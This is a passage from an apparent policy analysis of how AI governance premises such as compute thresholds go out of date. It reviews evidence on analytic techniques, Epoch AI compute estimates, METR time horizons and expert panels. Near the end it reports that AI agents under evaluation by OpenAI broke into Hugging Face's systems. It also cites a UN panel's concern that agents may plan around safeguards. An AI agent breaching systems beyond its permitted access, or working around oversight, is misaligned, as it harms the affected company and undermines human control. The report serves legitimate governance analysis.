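Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more thoroughly than the key assumptions check. The analyst draws up a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In a step similar to the key assumptions check, the analyst then considers whether the conclusion would hold if the assumptions changed.

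Early trials gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two controlled experiments, published in 2000, with analysts at American military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no background in intelligence work.

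*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training in ACH and used it. The others worked however they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. Dhami and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to calculate the correct answer, the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46%.

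| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Checked whether the conclusion survived a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took account of how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
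| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The control group's totals are smaller because they leave out analysts whose work Dhami and colleagues could not score on that measure. Trained analysts tested their assumptions much more often but were no more likely to find the right answer. They were also less consistent and mostly ignored the population shares, which ACH gives no guidance on using. Analysts in both groups gave probabilities for each tribe, and Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

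This experiment arguably gave assumption checks no chance to help, because the instructions guaranteed that all the information was accurate and analysts who questioned it had no errors to find. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better on real problems, which are much messier. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but less plausible for questioning assumptions, which is most useful when some of them are false. The trial does show that people can follow the procedure for checking assumptions without becoming more accurate, so a well-filled register of assumptions is not in itself evidence of good judgement.

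Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) made two broader criticisms of the techniques in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*. First, they argued that the techniques treat a bias as if it had only one direction. A procedure designed to reduce overconfidence may therefore push analysts into underconfidence, and nobody measures whether it has gone too far. Second, they doubted that splitting a problem into many small judgements makes the result more reliable, because each judgement adds its own random error. The inconsistent scoring in the tribe experiment fits this second criticism. Both criticisms apply to registers, since a reviewer told to look for outdated premises may start to reject sound ones, and any of the figures in a register with 40 confidence figures may be a careless guess.

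Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record that others can review and revise as events develop. This may be a better argument for a register than improved accuracy. Recording a premise with its date and evidence makes it easier for an outsider to check two years later, whether or not it improved the author's judgment, but this helps only if someone does check.

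### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member writes down possible reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method as a way to let people raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves out of politeness. A team reviewing a compute threshold could suppose that in 2029 most of the dangerous models fall below it, and then explain how that happened.

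In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Klein's original article cited only one study, from 1989, in which people produced about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Klein described this as a better ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.

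The most encouraging trial Collins describes, from 2016, involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Small teams had 45 minutes to identify risks in a real past project, which had added a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges who did not know which method each team had used found that the premortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams. The premortem teams were also better at identifying serious risks that the original project had missed. This is close to what a checker of AI premises needs, because the judges could compare the teams' lists with what had happened.

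Other results are less favourable. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, again found that the exercise reduced confidence in a plan, but groups did no better than individuals. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four experiments on sports predictions, health goals and word puzzles, with 2,345 participants in total. Premortems reduced confidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

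Blaming outside causes may do less harm in this field, since a new training method is outside a policy researcher's control and participants in a premortem should raise it. The lack of action is more worrying, because a team could correctly predict that distillation will undermine its threshold and then publish the proposal unchanged.

Most of these experiments measured confidence, and lower confidence is an improvement only for people who are overconfident, as many are. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys of 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The first error is larger, so the officials were especially prone to believe false statements. Reviewers with the same bias would tend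 to confirm a listed premise when asked whether it still holds. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, so an organisation could train its reviewers in the same way before they fill in a register's confidence figures. But lowering every figure by the same amount would not help a reviewer tell outdated premises from sound ones.

### A test on the proposals of 2023

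Dewar and colleagues caution that no short-term test can prove a planning method. Their caveat applies to all these experiments, most of which measured results within hours. AI governance researchers can avoid some of the wait for longer-term results by testing methods on old proposals, because many technical premises from the end of 2023, nearly three years ago, have since held or failed.

Scholars of intelligence analysis have already scored old judgements in this way. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites three such studies. One study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts about the Middle East found underconfidence. Another of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence that lessened over time, and a third of 99 American forecasts found poor calibration overall. These differing results are a good reason not to assume that AI governance researchers err in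 one particular direction.

A retrospective test of registers might have two coders read each of several dozen proposals from 2023 and write down its technical premises as claims that could turn out to be false. A separate panel, which does not see the proposals, would judge whether each premise is still true in late 2026. The organisers would then randomly assign governance researchers to review the premises unaided, with a key assumptions check, or by filling in a full register entry with a confidence figure and a signpost. Using only evidence from before 2024, each researcher would estimate the probability that each premise will fail by late 2026.

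Without random assignment, a comparison of proposals that list their assumptions with proposals that don't would be hard to interpret, because careful authors probably both list their assumptions and choose better ones.

The organisers would have to count both missed failures and false alarms. Suppose that 40 of 200 premises have failed. A reviewer using a register flags 36 of the 40, and an unaided reviewer flags 30. But the register user also flags 96 of the 160 sound premises, compared with 16 for the unaided reviewer. Only 27% of the register user's warnings are right, compared with 65% of the unaided reviewer's. A register with this effect would have made its user flag more premises without making them better at telling failed premises from sound ones.

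The organisers could score the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the premise failed, 0 if it held). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But if a fifth of the premises failed, somebody who knew only that and answered 20% every time would score 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A check that scored between 0.16 and 0.25 might have taught its users nothing about individual premises, so a useful check should score below 0.16.

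The panel will probably mark the strong version of the compute premise as failed but may well mark the weak version as sound, so the result depends heavily on the coders' wording. The coders should choose the version that the proposal relies on and settle its wording before anyone judges the outcome. Many proposals from 2023 share this premise, and the analysis should treat their versions as one case because they will mostly hold or fail together.

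Coders may also read their own opinions into a proposal. In the study of 99 American forecasts, outside analysts stated their own forecasts before inferring probabilities from the intelligence reports. The study concluded that a prediction market was more accurate than the reports, but Mandel disputed that conclusion in *Too soon to tell* (2019). Coders for a test of registers should record what the proposal says before anyone asks for their own views.

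Hindsight is harder to deal with. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes that even experts exaggerate what they would have known in advance, and every governance researcher today has heard of reasoning models. Random assignment spreads this knowledge across the groups, but if everyone flags the compute premise, the trial cannot show which method is better. Less well-known premises would be more informative, such as the claim that post-training uses little compute. The organisers could also run the same trial on proposals from 2026, seal the answers and score them in 2029. That would take three years, but no reviewer would know the outcome when answering.

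## Tracking data on compute, capability and training methods

The signpost in the example register entry depends on each leading model's training compute and its rank on capability tests. Developers of closed models often don't disclose training compute, and their own test results are hard to compare with those of rivals. Researchers therefore usually take both numbers from outside organisations that track AI. These organisations estimate much of what they publish, so a register that relies on their figures needs to account for errors in them.

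### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes two main methods. The first counts operations. For each token in the training data, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly

*C* = 6 × *P* × *n*

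where *P* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of tokens, counting any repeats. Epoch AI used this formula for the reinforcement learning behind Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft ran 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, this makes 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 10,000 is the middle of the range on a published graph and may not be the true average.

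The second method starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its early image model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The chip's rated speed is 125 trillion operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips reached 30% of their rated speed:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

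The 30% is called the utilisation. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, and at 50% the answer would be 1.35 × 10²². Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers rarely publish their utilisation. In one analysis of its data, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

If a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. These estimates cannot be used to test the compute premise, and Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. If a developer found a way to build a top-ten model with very little compute, the model's high scores would lead to a high compute estimate, and the signpost would miss the kind of model it was designed to detect.

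Epoch AI also labels each estimate by its uncertainty, and each label corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. The register's signpost counts only models whose compute is "clearly below" 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be defined as having the whole interval below that threshold.

| Label | 90% interval | Highest estimate that is clearly below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
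| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because it had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. A closed model with equally poor evidence would count towards the signpost only if its estimate were at most about a thirtieth of the threshold. The reasoning model R1 is fairly open, and its benchmark scores were very similar to those of OpenAI's o1, but it would narrowly miss the signpost even with the narrowest interval. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that the reinforcement learning that helped turn it into R1 took about 6 × 10²³, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ in total. The narrowest interval extends to three times that estimate, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is just above the threshold.

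Epoch AI's estimates also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the AI Act includes. If generating data added 25% to the total, a model that Epoch AI estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What the capability measures can test

Researchers can use compute estimates to test premises about inputs, such as how many models exceed a compute threshold or how many companies can afford to build such a model. To test whether compute tracks capability, they also need to measure what the models can do.

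Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. This helps because any one benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Researchers can use the index alone to test premises about pace, such as the premise that regulators will have two years to prepare between one level of capability and the next. They can use it to test the compute premise only for models that also have a compute estimate from a source other than benchmarks.

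The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, publishes a more concrete measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve is

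probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

which is one half when *t* = *h*. The number *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizon come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so researchers can use it to test premises about those fields, such as the premise that no AI system can carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert a full working day. The horizon is a poor test of the premise that a person will have to check on an AI agent every few hours, because it measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. It is also a poor guide to ordinary jobs, because METR's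 tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee, not an experienced one, could do in two hours.

### Measured and guessed figures in the 2025 analysis

Much of the evidence against the compute premise, including the comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high, comes from a 2025 article that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. According to the article, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Heim and Koessler's figures roughly agree. Pre-training's share of the total is 99% if post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 88% if it uses 14% as much, which is their highest case.

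The article's benchmark scores are measurements, but its figure for o1-high's additional training compute (less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute) is a guess. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used a higher limit of 20% for a group of reasoning models that included o1-high.

The claim that reasoning training compute grew tenfold every three to five months has even less support. Epoch AI's main evidence is a graph from OpenAI's launch of o3, which shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the graph counted. Epoch AI infers that it was reasoning training compute, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on the AIME mathematics competition, which would be very unlikely if that were its total training compute. This inference is convincing, but one increase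 between two models is not enough to establish a trend.

The article also describes compute that the rules partly miss. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate training data for its phi-4 model, which took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Kimi K2's developers had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria, and a simple count of operations does not neatly capture this work. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The article doesn't estimate how much compute reward models use, so readers can't tell whether the omission is large enough to matter for a threshold.

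Epoch AI has also estimated how much pre-training compute would be needed to match the gains from reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1-high, and divided that by the compute GPT-4o had used. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about nine. If this ratio held generally, a model pre-trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then given reasoning training could score as well as a model without it pre-trained at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

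The factor of nine doesn't hold generally enough for a regulator to divide the threshold by it. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and roughly half of the gain came from longer reasoning at run time. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with easily checked answers, which reasoning training improves most. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, and they are better evidence that the relation between compute and capability has weakened than of the size of the change.

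### Turning a series into a signpost

To turn a series into a signpost, somebody has to choose a level that would cast doubt on a premise and work out how much warning it gives. Take the premise that pre-training accounts for nearly all training compute. It has plainly failed by the time reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training. Suppose that reasoning training starts at a fraction *s* of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every *m* months, while pre-training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The two are equal after

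*t* = −log₁₀ *s* / (1/*m* − (log₁₀ *g*)/12) months

If reasoning training starts at 10%, the top of the fraction is 1, and the formula gives these times:

| Time for reasoning training to grow tenfold | Pre-training grows 4× a year | Pre-training grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 months | 5.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 5 months | 6.7 months | 7.1 months |
| 12 months | 30 months | 40 months |

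The first three rows assume, without predicting, that growth continues at the rates from the 2025 article, which would give a regulator about four to seven months of warning. This result depends heavily on the single jump from o1 to o3. If reasoning training grew tenfold in a year instead of in three to five months, as in the last row, the warning would stretch to about three years. The starting share matters less, since starting at 1% instead of 10% only doubles the time.

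The signpost suggested earlier for Heim and Koessler's claim was post-training compute reaching 15% of pre-training compute. By the same formula, this would give three to six months' warning before the two were equal, at the fast growth rates. A regulator that needed a year to agree on capability tests would have to set the signpost somewhere between 0.04% and 2%. But fine-tuning typically used about 1% already, so it could have triggered a signpost in that range before anyone had trained a reasoning model. A better signpost would be based on growth. For instance, it could be a tenfold increase in post-training compute between two successive models from the same developer, which the jump from o1 to o3 would have triggered.

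Neither signpost would detect every capable reasoning model. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training its base model, and for Phi-4-reasoning it used less than 0.01% as much. Both models still did well on benchmarks, probably because their developers had first trained them on examples written by other reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that good scores are therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning training a model had.

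### What happened after 2024

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. If its reasoning training had used 10% as much compute as its pre-training, the newest models would have used equal amounts for both between about April and July 2025. This probably did not happen. Epoch AI thought that even o3, released in April 2025, had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than its base model. Since o3 had ten times as much reasoning training as o1, the share for o1 would be under 2% if both came from the same base model, which is uncertain. Starting from 2%, reasoning training would match pre-training six to twelve months after o1's release, between June and December 2025.

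Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (26 September 2025) still described the crossing as something that would happen soon. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, let alone for each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell whether the crossing has happened since, even though it was well defined.

In November 2026, OpenAI published some indirect evidence, the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Starting with GPT-5.3, pre-training has improved again.

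This supports the view that the compute premise weakened after 2023, but perplexity doesn't measure how much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the comparison. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. If OpenAI has started to scale up pre-training again, reasoning training's share of total compute may have fallen.

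A better signpost would have been a new flagship model that outperformed its predecessor with less training compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have time to apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one.

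Epoch AI's article appeared within two months of GPT-5's release, soon enough to be useful. Three days after the article appeared, California enacted SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

GPT-5 is strong evidence against the premise that more training compute means a more capable model. It is weaker evidence against using a compute threshold as a filter, because a filter fails only if the more capable model falls below the threshold, and Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4.5 doesn't show that GPT-5 did. The result also depends on counting only the final training runs, as Epoch AI did. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

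Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but nobody can check the prediction without an estimate of their training compute. If it was right, ranking models by compute may have become partly reliable again, and a regulator who dropped the premise in September 2025 would have acted too soon.

The most direct recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the capabilities index. METR was confident that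 faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

If capability per unit of compute is rising faster than before, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date sooner. But METR studied only Anthropic. If Anthropic's efficiency has risen more than its competitors', lowering the threshold will not be enough, because Anthropic's models will be more capable than theirs at the same training compute.

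### Revisions and limits of the time horizon

A flaw in the data series can also trigger a signpost by mistake. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in how it fitted its curves, and the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that made each curve too shallow, which moved the point of 50% success towards longer tasks for the strongest models.

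The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mostly because the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite of about 230. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR counted only its private tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

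METR also found that better performance could produce a lower score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Task lengths are another source of error. When METR has no human completion times, its staff estimate how long a task takes a person, and 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four of the true value.

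Revisions can change the trend as well as individual values. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. A proposal that assumed regulators had a certain number of months to prepare would have had to shorten that period by about a fifth.

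The task set also limits how long a time horizon METR can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a signpost set at 24 hours could not have worked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A signpost based only on automatically scored tasks would have missed this weakness.

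Outsiders have raised further objections. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolates from the early doublings could underestimate how hard later ones will be.

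In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's artificial tasks and its small, biased sample of human testers.

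METR concedes much of this. In January, a main contributor to its original time horizon paper wrote on METR's site that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026). METR also reports that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. It describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. This answers doubts about their competence, but not about their small number or how typical they are. Naam's criticism weakens forecasts of when AI will do whole jobs more than it weakens a signpost about well-defined cyber tasks.

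To allow for these problems, a register entry should include the version of the data series, so that a revision leads to a recalculation rather than a false alarm. It should also specify which point in the confidence interval must pass the threshold. If a 10-hour signpost required the lower end to pass, Opus 4.6 would not have triggered it, because its central estimate was 12 hours but its lower end was half that, 6 hours. Using the lower end avoids false alarms but delays the warning, so a regulator that needs a long time to prepare may prefer to use the central estimate and accept some false alarms.

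### Missing models and the independence of the trackers

A tracker can only include models that its maintainers have tested. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Models that developers haven't released are a bigger gap. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three recent internal models. As thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in capability, while the internal ones show a lasting acceleration. A reviewer who relied on public data might therefore conclude that a premise about the pace of progress still held months after it had failed.

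Only the companies can fill that gap, and they can set conditions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says it could share its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But it admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A register could cite the assessment as a reason to review the compute premise early, but it should give the finding less confidence than one that outsiders can recalculate.

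METR also depends on developers for early access, so it has a reason to avoid disputes with them. In 2025, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewed a risk report by Anthropic (METR, 2025). This doesn't show that METR favours either company, and its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was inconvenient for Anthropic.

The 2025 article on compute raises a different concern. It lists writers from Google DeepMind, which develops models that compute thresholds are meant to cover, so they may have had an interest in concluding that the thresholds are unreliable. However, the article defends some uses of compute thresholds, and one of its suggested alternatives, regulating whole companies, would not obviously be easier on Google. Epoch AI's later analysis of GPT-5, which lists no Google DeepMind writers, also gives some support to the article's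 conclusion.

Publishing the data is a better safeguard against bias than a tracker's assurances that it is independent. METR publishes its analysis code and the raw data behind its time horizons, and Epoch AI publishes its estimation methods and a confidence label for each estimate, so a critic can find an error without proving bias. A register entry should record whether outsiders can reproduce a number, who funds the tracker, and whether a developer could stop it from publishing.

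## Technical advisers and expert panels

Registers and data series cover only premises that someone has thought to write down or measure. A standing technical adviser (a person or panel with a continuing duty to check technical claims) can sometimes find outdated premises that these methods miss.

People who drafted rules in 2023 had little reason to write down the premise that regulation should target a single AI model, because there was no obvious alternative. An engineer who simultaneously runs hundreds of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) would probably question that premise on first reading.

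Advisers can also react to a new method before anyone has measured it. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, outsiders had no data series for reasoning training, and the graph behind Epoch AI's growth estimate came out four months later. A specialist could have warned immediately that the usual compute figures were incomplete. Advisers can also correct misreadings. When METR fixed its curve-fitting error in March, a policy researcher comparing the old and new charts might have mistakenly concluded that recent models had got worse.

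One-time peer review catches only the errors that exist at the time. In 2024, a good reviewer would have accepted Heim and Koessler's advice to leave post-training out of the compute count. A year later that advice was going out of date, and the reviewer had no duty to recheck it. Standing advisers, by contrast, stop being outsiders over the years and get used to the assumptions of the people they work with. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders might be better at seeing which assumptions are vulnerable.

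### The main expert bodies

Three large expert bodies now inform governments about AI. The table draws on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) for the EU's panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* for the UN's, and AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) for the third.

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
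|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 experts, appointed on 1 June 2026 for two years | 40 experts, appointed in February 2026 | More than 100 experts, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations |
| Task | Advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI every year | Summarise the scientific evidence for policymakers |
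| Powers | Can send the AI Office formal alerts and ask it to obtain information from companies | None over companies or governments | None |
| Examples of output | Special meeting on 9 October 2026 | Preliminary report on 1 July 2026, thematic brief on 21 September 2026 | Full report in January 2025, key updates in October and November 2025 |

The three bodies share members. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix helped write the report's first key update and also sit on the EU panel. If all three bodies announced that a premise had failed, a register should not list this as three independent findings.

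### How the International AI Safety Report changed its account

The International AI Safety Report is probably the clearest case of an expert body revising a technical premise. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain when the January 2025 edition came out. By that October, millions of people were using them every day. The report's writers decided that one report a year was too slow and started publishing shorter key updates in between.

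Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first of these, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on 15 October. According to its abstract, reproduced by the Quebec research institute Mila, new training techniques have enabled AI systems to reason step by step and work on their own for longer. The same change weakened the compute premise. The report's publication came ten months after the release of o1 and 16 days after California enacted SB 53.

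Earlier publication might not have changed the law. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a legislator would have had to work out alone that "new training techniques" were relevant to a number in a bill. Without recommending any policy, each update could list the common governance premises it makes more or less likely. A legislator could then look up "training compute is a good proxy for capability" and see that the evidence had changed.

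### The UN panel and the move from models to agents

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also responded quickly to new evidence about AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published an assessment about two months later. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel finds that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents, and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. It also questions whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

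If the panel is right, compute thresholds have a problem that changing the number would not fix. They apply to a model based on the compute used to train it. A thousand copies of that model working together have the same training compute as one copy, though they may be able to do much more harm. But the panel has no power to set rules, and its brief has not changed any threshold.

The brief came out quickly because the panel can publish on a topic whenever it sees a need. Its next annual report is not due until May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had asked for this kind of flexibility in its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), while governments were still negotiating the panel's design. It proposed that each working group write a semi-annual report and an update six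 months later, with special reports on urgent topics. Working groups would release these as preliminary drafts without waiting for the whole panel.

The panel's rule for its annual report is less suited to detecting outdated premises. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She also said that evidence often reaches policymakers too late. A consensus rule makes this delay worse, because the first people to notice that a premise no longer holds are usually a few specialists who have not yet convinced their colleagues. The rule does protect sound premises from hasty rejection. The panel could keep most of that benefit and still give early warning by publishing minority views with the number of members who hold them.

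### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's panel is the only one of the three with formal powers. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model or designate it as having systemic risk, even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

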